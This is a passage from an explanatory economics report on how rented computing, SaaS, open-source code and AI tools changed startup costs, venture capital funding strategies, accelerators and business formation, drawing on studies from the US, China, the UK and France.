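| 200,000 | $350,000 | $340,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,750,000 | $1,300,000 |

Building saves money only above about 182,000 sales a year, or $9 million in revenue. At 200,000 sales a year, the company would need 15 years to earn back the $150,000. At a million, it would need four months, although a provider would probably offer a customer that large a discount to keep it. For a startup that has yet to make a sale, renting replaces a $150,000 outlay and a six-month delay with a charge of $1.75 per sale.

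The delay may matter as much as the money. Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* covers companies that incorporated through Atlas, a Stripe service that sets up a US company, a bank account and card payments within two business days. Of the 23,000 companies that used it in 2025, 20% charged a customer within 30 days, compared with 8% of those that signed up in 2020. Part of the rise came from a change in January 2025 that let Atlas companies take payments before receiving a US tax number, which some foreign founders had waited up to five months to get. Stripe also has an interest in showing that its customers get started quickly. AI tools were helping founders build products faster in the same years, so the figures don't show how much the payment service contributed.

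Subscriptions save companies less on work that depends on judgement. A small company can now subscribe to bookkeeping software for less than $100 a month, a tiny fraction of Redfin's accounting bill, but companies still pay accountants and lawyers to defend tax returns and decide when to count a three-year contract as revenue.

### A rented tool that changed results

Some subscription tools let companies do things they would otherwise rarely have done. One example is A/B testing, in which a website shows one version of a page to half its visitors and a second version to the rest, then compares how many in each group sign up or buy. Large internet companies built their own systems for this. In the 2010s, Optimizely and a few competitors began selling it as a service that any site could add.

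Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, tracked 35,918 technology startups weekly from April 2015 to July 2018. They used a service that scans websites to find when each startup began or stopped using an A/B testing tool. They measured traffic to each startup's site with estimates of page views.

Startups that used a testing tool had 280% more page views than those that didn't, mostly because stronger companies were more likely to use the tools. The difference fell to 46% when the researchers compared each startup only with itself before and after adoption, to about 12% when they also controlled for the number of other web tools it was using, and to 8.5% when they added its existing growth trend. They settled on an estimate of roughly 10%.

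The timing supports them. Startups that adopted a tool were not growing unusually fast in the year before, and the gain took about a year to appear. The researchers also ran the same analysis on startups that adopted an online font library, which should hardly change traffic, and found no evidence of a similar effect. They still could not rule out other causes, such as a startup hiring a good marketing manager in the same month it began testing. The gain was also in page views, which may not translate into revenue.

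The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022), reports a much larger improvement of 30% to 100% after a year of use. Because the two versions' estimates differ by a factor of three to ten, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The gains went mainly to companies more than about five years old. The youngest in the sample, about two years old, may even have done worse with the tools, though that result could be chance. Low traffic may be the reason. By a rough calculation, if 5% of visitors sign up, a site needs about 8,000 visitors for each version to detect reliably that a new page raises the rate to 6%. A site with 500 visitors a week would have to run the test for 32 weeks. The tools appeared to help young companies find out sooner that they had failed, since those that adopted them were more likely to drop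 to zero page views and stay there. That information is useful to investors who finance companies in stages.

The study covers one kind of tool, meant to help a company make better decisions, so it doesn't show whether renting payroll or payment software has a comparable effect. The drop from 46% to 12% also suggests that startups add many tools at about the time they grow, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the benefit of almost any subscription.

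### Bills that grow and suppliers that change their terms

Many business tools charge for each user, so subscriptions cost least when a company is smallest. A team of three with ten subscriptions at $25 per person a month pays $9,000 a year, while a company of 50 pays $150,000 for the same ten. Payment fees grow with sales, as the table shows. SaaS therefore reduces the cost of starting a company much more than the cost of growing one.

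A company that subscribes to software also depends on its supplier's decisions. Optimizely ended its free plan in December 2017, and Koning and colleagues saw hundreds of startups drop the service. Leaving a testing tool like Optimizely is fairly easy because the company's website works without it. Leaving a payment provider is harder because the provider holds the customers' card details, and a company that loses them in the move has to ask every customer with a subscription to enter a card again.

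Suppliers raised prices before SaaS too. When Microsoft replaced its old web licence for SQL Server in 2000, the price went from $2,999 to $4,999 per processor. But a company that already owned the old version could keep using it, whereas a company that stops paying for a subscription loses the software the same month. AI agents may make it easier to leave a supplier by making it cheaper to write simple replacements in-house.

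### Who maintains the free code

Open-source code has no supplier who can raise the price, but somebody has to fix its bugs and security holes. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 3,000 people, 5% of the developers in their data, wrote the code that accounts for 96% of the $8.8 trillion in estimated value. Some write it as part of their jobs at large companies. Others work unpaid, or live on consulting and paid products that they advertise to users of the free ones.

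AI coding tools have damaged that last way of making a living. The makers of Tailwind CSS, a free framework for designing web pages, earn money by selling ready-made page components. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, laid off three of his four engineers. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*, he had calculated that the company had about six months of money left. More people were using the framework than ever, but revenue had fallen by close to 80%, and visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023. Willison (2026) quotes Wathan's explanation: "The docs are the only way people find out about our commercial products". Programmers who once looked up an instruction on Tailwind's site now ask an AI assistant, or let it write the page.

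Lost visits probably don't explain the whole fall in revenue. If sales had fallen only as much as traffic, revenue would be down by about 40%. An AI assistant can also produce the kind of page component that Tailwind sells, so some programmers who know about the paid products may no longer need them.

Koren and colleagues modeled what happens if this becomes common. In their model, developers decide whether to start a project by comparing the effort it takes with the reward they expect from users, such as reputation, consulting work or sales. AI makes projects easier to write by helping developers build on existing code, but it also reduces the reward, because people who let an AI agent choose and assemble the components never visit the project.

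If 70% of use goes through AI agents, the paper's preferred values make development about 12% cheaper. As many projects would then start as before if the reward per user fell by about 11%, to 0.3^0.1, or 0.89, of its old level. (The 0.3 is the share of users who still come directly, and the 0.1 reflects how much more strongly developers respond to rewards than to cheaper tools.) But if developers earn only from direct users, they lose 70%. The paper's formulas then give a fall of about 74% in the number of new projects and 70% in the number that developers release for others to use. Avoiding any fall would require people who use code through AI to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users do, or 84% of developers' income to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the code, such as foundation grants or company contracts.

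The result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards come from direct users. That fits Tailwind well, but not a project that a large company pays its own engineers to maintain. Some of the model's values are also borrowed from elsewhere. In place of an estimate of how easily users switch between open-source packages, it uses one from a study of video games. The predicted collapse has not happened so far. Developers are still sending more and more code to public projects on GitHub, which fits the model's short run, when AI has made code easier to write but users still deal with projects directly.

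The maintainers' workload has already grown. Koren and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a free program for transferring data, who said AI-generated junk made up 20% of the security reports he received in 2025. Volunteers spent hours checking for faults that did not exist. If maintainers give up, the code will still be free to download, but the companies that use it will have to find and fix faults themselves or pay someone else to.

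## How cheaper trials changed venture capital

By the late 2000s a founder could rent servers by the hour, run a free database and pay for card processing only when somebody bought something. Investors therefore needed less money to find out whether anyone wanted the product. In a 2018 *Journal of Financial Economics* paper, Ewens and colleagues studied how venture capitalists responded. Their paper is the main attempt to separate the cloud's effect on startup funding from other changes in those years.

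### When a trial is worth paying for

In the paper's model, an investor funds a startup in two rounds and can stop after the first. The decision depends on five quantities.

- X is the money for the first round, which pays for a trial, such as building a prototype and seeing whether customers use it.
- Y is the money for the second round.
- V is what the company is worth if it succeeds in the end. If it fails, it is worth nothing.
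- p1 is the chance that the trial goes well.
- pS is the chance that the company succeeds in the end, once the trial has gone well.

If the trial goes badly, the odds are so poor that the investor does better to stop than to spend Y. If it goes well, the investor pays Y for a pS chance of V, so the startup is worth pS × V − Y just before the second round. Before the trial it is worth p1 times that amount. The investor pays for the trial only if this exceeds X, which means that

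p1 > X / (pS × V − Y)

Ewens and colleagues give the example of a startup that needs $4 million for a trial and $10 million for a second round. If the trial goes well, the startup has a 40% chance of becoming worth $100 million, so its expected value is $40 million minus the $10 million second round, or $30 million. Investors will fund the trial only if its chance of going well is above 13.3% (4/30). If the trial costs $2 million, the threshold drops to 6.7% (2/30). A startup whose trial has a 10% chance of going well can then raise money, which it could not do when the trial cost $4 million.

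That startup is a long shot, with a small chance of a large success. Cheaper trials also let in plainly weaker businesses, such as a startup that has a 20% chance of a good trial but would be worth only $15 million after one. Both startups are worth $3 million before the trial, so both are bad investments if the trial costs $4 million and good ones if it costs $2 million. Which kind investors chose matters because long shots occasionally become very large companies.

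The step-up, a company's valuation just before its second round divided by its valuation just after the first, can distinguish them. It is $30 million over $3 million, or 10, for the long shot and $15 million over $3 million, or 5, for the weaker business. In this model the step-up always equals 1 divided by p1. If investors used cheaper trials to back more long shots, more startups should have failed after the first round, and the survivors should have had larger step-ups.

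Two of the three economists, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, had earlier shown how much the option to stop can be worth. Their example in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (2015) is a startup that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of becoming worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, so nobody should fund it outright. But an investor might first run a trial with a 10% chance of going well. A good result raises the startup's chance of success to 10%, and a bad one lowers it to zero. After a good result, the startup is worth $100 million minus the $11 million it needs, or $89 million. The investor should therefore pay up to 10% of that, $8.9 million, for the trial, even though it adds to the cost of a project that was already too expensive.

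A cheaper trial can also make a much bigger project possible. If the trial in this example costs $5.5 million instead of $8.9 million, the investor can accept a second round of $45 million instead of $11 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give nuclear power as an example, where a test reactor can cost $4 billion. Faster computers made it cheaper to simulate the inside of a reactor, and Bill Gates said this was the reason for new interest in nuclear startups such as TerraPower, which he backed.

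### Comparing industries before and after 2006

Ewens and colleagues tested the model's predictions about investors using VentureSource, a Dow Jones database of venture capital deals. Their sample covers 8,961 US startups that raised a first early-stage round between 2002 and 2010, and the 2,815 investors who funded those rounds.

They sorted industries rather than individual companies by how much the cloud could help, because a company's decision to use the cloud might depend on how well it was doing, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect. They counted how many company descriptions in each industry contained the words "online", "e-commerce", "hosting" or "web". Eight industries stood out, among them software, consumer information services, retailers and travel. In the other 19, such as drugs, medical devices, semiconductors and energy, almost no descriptions used those words.

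The economists then measured how the eight cloud industries changed from 2002–2005 to 2006–2010 and compared that with the change in the other 19. In most comparisons they controlled for the year, the broad industry and the startup's home state. When comparing first-round size and board seats, they also controlled for the number of investors in the round. In some versions they also compared each venture firm's cloud-industry deals only with its own other deals. The gap between the two groups was not widening before 2006.

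### Smaller first rounds, and more of them

First funding rounds in the cloud industries shrank by 15% to 27%, or $670,000 to $1.3 million on average, relative to those in other industries. The 15% comes from comparing deals made by the same venture firm, and the larger figures come from comparing all deals. So established firms wrote smaller cheques, and new investors writing smaller cheques also entered the market. The fall was similar for small, medium and large first rounds.

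The saving did not last as the companies grew. Among startups that survived at least three years, those in the cloud industries had raised about 20% less one year after their first round and about 10% less after two years. After three years the gap was about 1%, give or take 11%, and it stayed close to zero until the fifth year. This would be expected if the cloud cut the cost of starting a company but not the cost of growing it. Dropbox fits this pattern, since it rented storage while it was small and later built its own.

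Many more startups raised a first round of venture capital after 2006. In the cloud industries, the number rose from about 375 a year to more than 700, while in other industries it rose from about 350 to 450. If the cloud industries had grown only as fast as the others, fewer than 500 of their startups would have raised a first round each year, so there were more than 200 extra a year. Ewens and colleagues calculate that an established venture firm made about three extra first investments in cloud industries every four years, though the estimates in their results table seem to imply fewer. A fund typically makes 10 to 15 investments in all.

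Investors also treated these startups differently. The table shows changes in the cloud industries relative to other industries, comparing each venture firm only with itself. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant. The last column covers only investors with at least three deals before 2006.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Change, all investors | Change, established investors |
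|---|---|---|---|
| An investor joined the board at the first round | 14% | 3 points lower* | 5 points lower |
| Average age of founders | 40 years | 5% lower | 4% lower |
| A founder had started a company before | 26% | 4 points lower | 5 points lower |
| The startup raised more money or found a buyer | 57% | 2 points lower* | 5 points lower |
| The startup had failed by the end of 2015 | 51% | 1 point higher* | 5 points higher |

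The clearest change was that funded founding teams were about two years younger and less likely to include someone who had started a company before. The evidence for changes in board seats, further funding and failures is strong only for established investors, which suggests that these changes came from experienced firms deliberately working differently rather than from careless newcomers. The board figures are the least reliable, because the economists couldn't always find out when an investor had joined a board.

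Ewens and colleagues report that step-ups rose by 15% to 20%, though the estimates in their results table work out to 22% to 26%. The increase was largest for startups whose founders had no previous company, as the long-shot explanation predicts, but young founders did not clearly differ from older ones. Among established investors' startups that were sold or went public, the price was also higher relative to the money invested.

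This is the main evidence that investors were backing long shots and not just worse companies. It rests on 1,066 startups, about one in eight of the sample, because most valuations are private. Some of the valuations came from Correlation Ventures, a fund that two of the economists advise and invest in. A rough check against the model gives mixed support. If the step-up equals 1 divided by p1, a rise of 15% to 20% means that p1 fell by 13% to 17%, or seven to ten percentage points from the sample's 57% follow-on rate. The measured drop was five points for established investors, which is close enough given the margin of error, but only two points for investors as a whole.

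### Other things that happened after 2005

A fall of 15% to 27% is far smaller than the one founders and investors described. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf repeat an industry estimate that the cost of a first trial of a web business fell 99% in a decade, from $5 million to under $50,000. Ewens and colleagues point out that not every company in a cloud industry used the cloud, which makes the average fall smaller. That can explain only part of the gap. If only a quarter of the companies benefited and nothing changed for the rest, a 20% average fall would mean an 80% fall for that quarter, still well short of 99%. The simpler explanation is that first rounds mostly pay for people, and the cloud did not lower engineers' salaries.

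First rounds shrank by $670,000 or more, far more than the $60,000 cost of the 20 servers in the rent-or-buy example. Savings on hardware can't explain the whole fall unless startups had been buying hundreds of servers. Some of it may have come from lower wage bills, because startups needed fewer people to look after machines, from investors choosing to fund shorter trials, or from new startups that never needed much money. Investors decide the size of a round, so it can change even when costs don't. Axios' *Making sense of venture capital's AI paradox* (2025) reported that rounds were getting bigger even as AI coding tools lowered startups' costs, and gave as one possible reason that round size doesn't always match what a startup needs.

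Open-source code is the strongest alternative explanation to the cloud, since it helped the same companies in the same years. Ewens and colleagues found that Google searches for "open source software" and the programming language Python were already high before 2006 and stayed roughly flat, while searches for Ruby on Rails took off two years before Amazon launched its cloud service. But searches are a poor measure of how many startups used free code to replace paid software or programmers. Ewens and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that cheaper code would have worked in the same way as cheaper servers. Their results are therefore better evidence that cheaper trials changed venture capital than that Amazon in particular caused the change.

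The paper's evidence that the iPhone doesn't explain its results is more convincing. Apple's App Store opened in 2008, well after first funding rounds began to shrink, and leaving out every startup that mentioned mobile apps barely changed the results. The paper has no similar test for Facebook, which opened to outside developers in 2007 and gave web startups a cheap way to find users.

The 2008 financial crisis mostly hit venture capital in 2009, when the number of deals fell by a quarter, before rising 15% in 2010. Leaving out 2009 made no material difference to the results. A credit squeeze should also have hurt expensive fields such as biotech and energy more than web startups, but it would have had to hurt web startups more to explain their smaller rounds.

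To check that 2006 was special, Ewens and colleagues compared 2005 with 2006 alone, and 2006 with 2007 alone. Neither comparison showed a significant change. They take this as a sign that no other sudden event affected their results, but two years of data can't reveal much, and the test can't distinguish a gradual shift to the cloud from any other gradual shift.

A boom in funding for web startups is harder to rule out, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's own work explains why. When investors expect money to be plentiful at the next round, they can safely give a startup less at the first, and they take more risks. Startups that raised money at busy times (the 75th percentile of activity) were 75% more likely to fail than those that raised it at quiet times (the 25th), but those that went public had higher valuations. Ewens and colleagues found the same pattern of smaller first rounds, more failures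 and bigger successes. A boom could explain their results only if it started around 2006 and favoured web startups over others.

One of the comparison industries, clean energy, had its own boom. About nine renewable energy startups a year raised a first round in 2002–2005, compared with more than 40 a year afterwards. If the boom also made their rounds larger, web rounds would look smaller by comparison. But these startups were only about 9% of the comparison group after 2005, so even doubling the size of their rounds would have raised the group's average by about a tenth.

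Every company in the sample raised venture capital. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf estimate that about 1,000 of the 500,000 businesses started in the US each year do so. A founder who would once have needed $500,000 from a venture firm but can now launch on savings drops out of the data, which raises the average round. A founder who couldn't raise anything before but now raises $300,000 enters it, which lowers the average. The measured fall therefore combines cheaper launches for the same kind of company with a change in which companies raised venture capital, so it doesn't show how much a given founder saved. Comparing each investor with itself doesn't remove the problem, because investors changed whom they funded. Ewens and colleagues would probably agree, since they were studying how investors adapted.

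### Spray and pray

Ewens and colleagues describe a strategy of putting a little money into many startups, supervising them lightly and abandoning most of them after the first round. Investors disparagingly call this "spray and pray". Naval Ravikant, founder of the investing platform AngelList, compared making an early investment to "throwing darts in the dark".

The paper's example shows why a sensible investor might back startups with lower odds of success when trials become cheaper. Suppose an investor has $20 million for first rounds. At the old price, that pays for five trials at $4 million, each with a 20% chance of going well. At the new price, it pays for ten trials at $2 million, each with a 10% chance. Either way, the investor can expect one startup to succeed, and in the paper's model would own two-thirds of a company then worth $30 million, a stake worth $20 million. But the investor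 who makes ten bets can expect nine failures instead of four, even though their judgement is no worse.

However, each of the ten founders gets less help. *A General Equilibrium Study of Venture Capitalists' Effort on Entrepreneurship* (Wu, 2024) cites a survey finding that venture capitalists work about 55 hours a week and spend 18 of them assisting their companies. That is 3.6 hours a week per startup for an investor with five startups, and 1.8 for an investor with ten. Ewens and colleagues found it odd that supervision fell just as the money moved to younger and less experienced founders, who presumably need supervision most.

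Wu's paper models this shortage of attention. In the model, a venture capitalist's effort makes a company more productive, but that effort is limited. When the upfront cost of a project falls, more borderline projects get funded, more venture capitalists enter the business and output per worker rises across the economy. But Wu concludes that government subsidies for startups' initial costs will achieve little unless the supply of people who can improve business ideas also grows. That supply seems to adjust slowly. The number of active venture firms was about 1,000 before the internet boom and has hovered around 5,500 since. Wu had no data on how venture capitalists divide their time between companies, so the model predicts the direction of these effects but not their size.

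Smaller first rounds let investors with less money enter the market. An investor with $5 million could not sensibly back companies that needed $4 million each, but could back twenty that needed $250,000. New funds specialised in these small early deals, under names such as micro-VCs, seed funds and super angels. Despite the name, most super angels raise money from outside investors and work much like small venture funds. The pattern may be repeating, since *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports another shift towards frequent, smaller investments after the release of ChatGPT.

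Accelerators offered some of the help that venture capitalists had stopped giving. An accelerator takes in a group of startups at once, usually for about three months, and gives them a little money, working space, mentors and introductions to investors. This description follows the business scholar Susan Cohen's definition, reproduced in Brookings' *Accelerating growth*. Most programmes end with a "demo day", when the whole group pitches to investors. One mentor can advise 20 founders at once, so the help costs much less per company than having someone sit on each company's board.

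*Accelerating Entrepreneurs and Ecosystems* (Hochberg, 2015) describes accelerators as a bundle of services that founders previously had to find and pay for one by one, and cites estimates of more than 3,000 programmes worldwide. Ewens and colleagues give a range of 300 to over 2,000, so there seems to be no agreed definition of an accelerator. *Innovation Accelerators* (2014), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports that investors had begun using accelerators to spread the risk of technology startups over a large pool. It also warns that the successful programmes may not be typical.

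Y Combinator opened in 2005, the year before Amazon rented out its first server, so the cloud can't have created accelerators. Cheap hardware and free code had already made small investments possible. In 2008 Graham said nobody had done quite the same thing earlier because starting a company had cost a lot more until recently, and that Y Combinator hadn't funded any biotech startups because they were still expensive. He saw himself as competing "more with employers than VCs", because he was persuading programmers to start companies instead of taking jobs. How much accelerators help is less clear. Ewens and colleagues cite research on a Chilean programme in which mentoring seemed to account for most of the benefit and the cash had little effect. Hochberg noted that there was still little research on the subject.

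### Fields where trials stayed expensive

A web startup can see within weeks whether visitors sign up. A company with a new cancer drug or a new way of generating electricity may spend years and tens of millions of dollars before it gets a result that clear. In the model, both the cost of a trial and the clarity of its result matter, because even a cheap trial is worthless if it doesn't change the investor's mind.

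Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expected money to leave the expensive fields. Venture funds get most of their capital from institutions such as pension funds and endowments, which are slow to respond to new opportunities, so more money for web startups would mean less for other startups, at least for a while. Ewens and colleagues later found no such drop in funding. Funds that specialised in the comparison industries did not raise less money, and the number of startups getting first rounds in those industries still rose by about 30%, although their share of first rounds fell from about 48% to 39%.

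Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, dispute that expensive trials were the main problem for venture capital in clean energy. Investors put more than $25 billion into clean technology between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half. The usual explanation is that energy companies need too much money for too long. Van den Heuvel and Popp tested this explanation with data on 149,358 US startups in energy, computing and biotech.

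Among energy startups with a digital product, such as smart sensors or battery software, those that eventually went public or found a buyer had raised an average of $50 million after their first major venture round. That was the same as computing companies and about half as much as other clean energy companies. If cost were the problem in clean energy, investors should have done well with these startups. They did for a few years, but digital energy startups that raised that round after 2014 did no better than the rest of the sector, and investors mostly stopped funding them. Biotech companies needed $80 million, but investors kept funding them.

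If energy startups had been short of funds, investors could have picked only the best of them, and those companies should have done much better than the ones investors passed over. Among startups launched from 2010 to 2016, computing and biotech companies with venture funding were about 36 percentage points more likely to be sold or go public than those without it. The gap was 12 points in digital energy and 3 in the rest of clean energy, and neither was clearly different from zero. These small gaps don't prove that energy startups had enough funding, because they could also mean that venture capitalists are bad at choosing energy companies or don't help them much.

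Van den Heuvel and Popp blame weak demand instead. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which nearly ended hopes of a national limit on carbon emissions, and venture capitalists became less willing to fund clean energy startups. Electricity from a new solar panel also sells for the same price as electricity from coal, so even a successful company rarely returns the 10 to 100 times their investment that venture capitalists look for.

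The formula represents weak demand as a low V. In the earlier example, cutting V from $100 million to $60 million lowers the value after a good trial from $30 million to $14 million and raises the threshold from 13.3% to 28.6%. Halving the cost of the trial would then only bring the threshold back to 14.3%. Expensive trials may also have hurt energy startups. Van den Heuvel and Popp's data don't rule this out, because they measured all the money a company raised before it was sold, which is mostly the cost to scale, rather than the cost of its first trial.

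Ewens and colleagues limited their sample to a few years before and after 2006, partly because gene-editing tools such as CRISPR may later have made it cheaper to start biotech companies too.

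## Whether more companies were started, and which costs did not fall

Very few new American businesses raise venture capital, so the growth in first rounds after 2006 can't show whether people started more companies overall. Answering that question requires a record of every new company, including those without investors, and a date when computing suddenly became cheaper.

### New companies in China

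China has both. Companies there must register with the government before they trade and deregister when they close. Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, used these records to count openings and closures in 89 industries each year from 2007 to 2018. Cloud prices fell sharply in 2013, when the government let foreign providers in as long as they worked with a Chinese partner. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM all announced Chinese services that year, Tencent and other local firms entered the market, and a long price war followed. (Amazon's 2006 launch is no use as a starting date for China, because its servers were far away and the government's filters could block them.)

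Lu and colleagues used keywords to measure each industry's exposure to the cloud, much as Ewens and colleagues had done for the US. They calculated the share of an industry's companies in 2012 whose registered description included "online", "web", "e-commerce", "hosting" or "software". Chinese companies may legally do only the business they have registered, so these descriptions are fairly reliable. Internet services and software scored highest, while farming, fishing and mining scored low.

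After 2013, the number of new companies was 13% to 25% higher for each standard deviation of exposure (a standard deviation measures the typical gap between industries). For an industry that would otherwise have had 40,000 new companies in a year, that means another 5,200 to 10,000. Existing companies in the exposed industries also became 13% to 16% more likely to close, compared with the average rate before 2013, and the rise was largest among the smallest firms. We should expect both openings and closures to rise if trying out a business became cheaper.

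Concentration fell by 22% to 35%. Lu and colleagues measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in an industry. The index is 0.10 for ten equal companies, and 0.30 if one company has half the market and five others have a tenth each.

The exposed industries were not pulling ahead before 2013, and the result held when the economists left out entrants that looked like subsidiaries of existing companies. But comparing industries can't show how many companies the country gained overall. If someone opens a web design firm instead of a restaurant, the exposed industry has one more company and the unexposed industry has one fewer. The gap between them grows by two, but China has no more companies than if the restaurant had opened. The government also issued guidance in July 2013 that encouraged small firms to use cloud services, so lower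 prices may not explain the whole difference.

Lu and colleagues ran the same comparison for AI and got nearly the opposite result. Industries more exposed to AI did not gain more new companies, and their concentration rose by between 11% and 19%. The largest third of firms became 22% less likely to close, while the smallest third became 1% more likely to. The economists argue that AI raised fixed costs, because a company had to collect a lot of data and hire specialists before it got any benefit, and that large companies could spread those costs over more sales.

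This was a different kind of AI from today's. The measure was the share of companies whose registration in 2012 mentioned terms such as "machine learning", "face recognition" or "automation". The industries that scored high on AI but low on the cloud were mostly manufacturers. The data stop in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. A startup can now rent a trained model and pay by use, as with a server, so it may not need the data or the specialists. The Chinese result is therefore weak evidence about how AI affects new companies now.

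### How young and small firms did with rented computing

Three studies examined firms that already existed, so their results concern survival and growth after launch. *Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2025) covers about 26,000 US factories a year from 2006 to 2014 and compares the computer services they bought from outside suppliers with the computers they owned. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis) uses data on 8,251 UK firms for 2008, 2013 and 2015. *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2024) uses French surveys from 2016 and 2018 of firms with at least ten employees.

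| Study | Young or small firms | Older or larger firms |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and McElheran, US factories | Up to five years old: 4.9% less likely to close with more outside computer services, 4.6% more likely to close with more computers of their own | 3.2% less likely to close with more outside services, 10% less likely with more computers of their own |
| DeStefano and colleagues, UK firms | Up to ten years old in 2008: the cloud raised employment by 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9% | No growth in employment or sales |
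| Caldarola and Fontanelli, French firms | Small cloud users' sales grew about 15% more over five years than those of similar non-users | Large cloud users' sales grew about 6% more |

The American effect is small. About 14.7% of young factories closed in an average year, and spending roughly 2.7 times as much on outside suppliers, which is what "more" means in the table, would lower that rate to about 14.0%. The result is only borderline significant, but the contrast with owned computers, which helped old factories survive and hurt young ones, makes it believable.

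Jin and McElheran's survey question covered all outside computer services, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the cloud. But they found that buying these services made young factories more productive only after 2009, about when cloud services became good enough for ordinary companies. New factories that belonged to established companies also gained, as long as the industry was new to the parent company. These factories had a parent to pay for computers, but their prospects were uncertain, which suggests that renting helped because of the uncertainty. Few of the young factories were startups in the usual sense. About 70% belonged to companies with more than one site, and the average young factory had 68 employees.

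Firms that move to the cloud may be those that would have grown anyway. DeStefano and colleagues therefore used the spread of fibre broadband across the UK between 2009 and 2014. Fibre made it practical to work on distant servers, and its speed falls with distance from the telephone exchange, so similar firms could have very different access because of where the cables ran. The researchers then estimated the effect of cloud use on growth, using only the differences in cloud use that fibre access predicted.

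Their estimate implies that after seven years a young firm on the cloud had about two and a half times as many employees as it would have had otherwise (51 instead of 20). This is far too large to apply to every young firm, because it describes only those that adopted the cloud because fibre arrived, and they probably had the most to gain. Fibre could also have helped them in other ways, though DeStefano and colleagues found little sign that it led firms to adopt other technologies, such as online selling. Employment also didn't rise at firms more than a kilometre from their exchange, where fibre was hardly faster than the old broadband.

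Caldarola and Fontanelli used lightning in the same way in their French study. Strikes damage network equipment and slow the spread of broadband, so firms in stormy places are less likely to use the cloud. This method gave a much larger effect on growth than a simple comparison did, and they treat its size with caution. The figures in the table come from the simple comparison, which controls for things like firm age, industry and existing technical staff.

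They also separated rented servers and storage from rented software. Only the software gave small firms a special advantage, and only if they already used other digital tools, such as online sales or large-scale data analysis. A small company with no software of its own has little to run on a rented server, but it can start using a rented accounting program the same day. The effect did not appear in advanced business services, perhaps because firms there were already highly digital.

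The British and French surveys leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, which include most companies in their first year. By 2015, only 17% of young firms in the British sample used the cloud, compared with 24% of older firms.

### Fewer young firms in the United States

Young companies' share of all US companies fell, although one would expect more of them if the cloud had made companies easier to start. New firms went from about 13% of all companies in the late 1980s to about 8% two decades later, according to *The Number of High-Growth, Job-Creating Young Firms is Declining*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In high technology, firms up to five years old went from 60% of all firms in 1982 to 38% in 2011, according to a Harvard Business Review article, and about half of that drop came after the dot-com bust had passed.

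Young firms were also growing more slowly. In *Where Has All The Skewness Gone?*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2015) found that until around 2000, fewer people were starting companies, but a small number of young firms still grew extremely fast. According to a VoxEU column on the research, a young firm at the 90th percentile of growth (one growing faster than 90% of the others) grew by just under 70% a year throughout the 1980s and 1990s. After 2000 that rate fell sharply.

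Timing explains part of the puzzle. The high-tech figures stop in 2011, five years after Amazon began renting out servers and only two years after young factories began to benefit from outside computer services. A deep recession in the middle of that period hurt high-tech startups more than other new businesses. About 11 percentage points of the 22-point decline came before anyone could rent a server by the hour.

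A falling share of young firms doesn't have to mean fewer of them. Suppose an industry has 100,000 firms and 60% are young. If it grows to 200,000 firms and the share drops to 38%, it has 76,000 young firms instead of 60,000. The share can fall because companies from an earlier boom survived and grew older. The Census Bureau database that Decker and colleagues used counts a business only once it has hired its first employee. A founder who builds and sells a product alone on rented servers doesn't appear in it, so cheaper launches could delay when a new company enters the statistics.

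The cloud probably helped too few kinds of business to matter much for the economy as a whole. Someone who opens a café for $200,000 spends most of it on premises, equipment and wages, and free computing would save perhaps one per cent. The keyword measures in China and the US both rest on the idea that the cloud helped mainly online businesses, and neither can detect much of an effect elsewhere. Ewens and colleagues' results imply more than 200 extra venture-backed startups a year in the cloud industries. That is a large increase for venture capital, but only 0.04% of the roughly 500,000 businesses that Americans start each year.

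This can't explain the fall in new high-tech companies, which the cloud should have helped most. Without the cloud, even fewer people might have started high-tech companies. The Chinese results and the extra first rounds support this, since new companies became more common in the industries that used the cloud most. But nobody can observe the US without the cloud, and almost any decline is compatible with the claim that it would otherwise have been worse.

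The other possibility is that starting a company got harder in other ways. Salgado, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that technology favouring skilled workers accounts for a significant part of the fall in US business formation over 30 years. When skilled workers earn more as employees, they give up more by starting a company. If two engineers' salaries each rise from $100,000 to $150,000, a year on their own startup costs them another $100,000 in lost pay, more than the $60,000 that the founders in the earlier example would have paid for 20 servers. Bessen, cited by Caldarola and Fontanelli, found that the largest firms' sales grew faster in industries that depend heavily on IT, and linked rising concentration to the software that such firms build for themselves. Startups can't rent that software, such as a large retailer's private logistics system, the way they can rent an accounting program.

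Bessen's explanation fits the slowdown among the fastest-growing young firms better than one based on launch costs, because those firms had already launched. They were held back later, when they were trying to win customers from companies that were already big.

### Staff, customers and bigger rounds

The young British firms that grew after moving to the cloud did so mostly by hiring. The estimates for sales and employment together imply that sales per worker were only about 10% higher after seven years. The firm that went from 20 employees to 51 had 31 more salaries to pay, however little it spent on servers. DeStefano and colleagues also found that firms on the cloud invested 42% less in IT per employee, but the fall came from older firms. Young firms showed no significant drop, so a smaller equipment budget doesn't seem to be what helped them grow.

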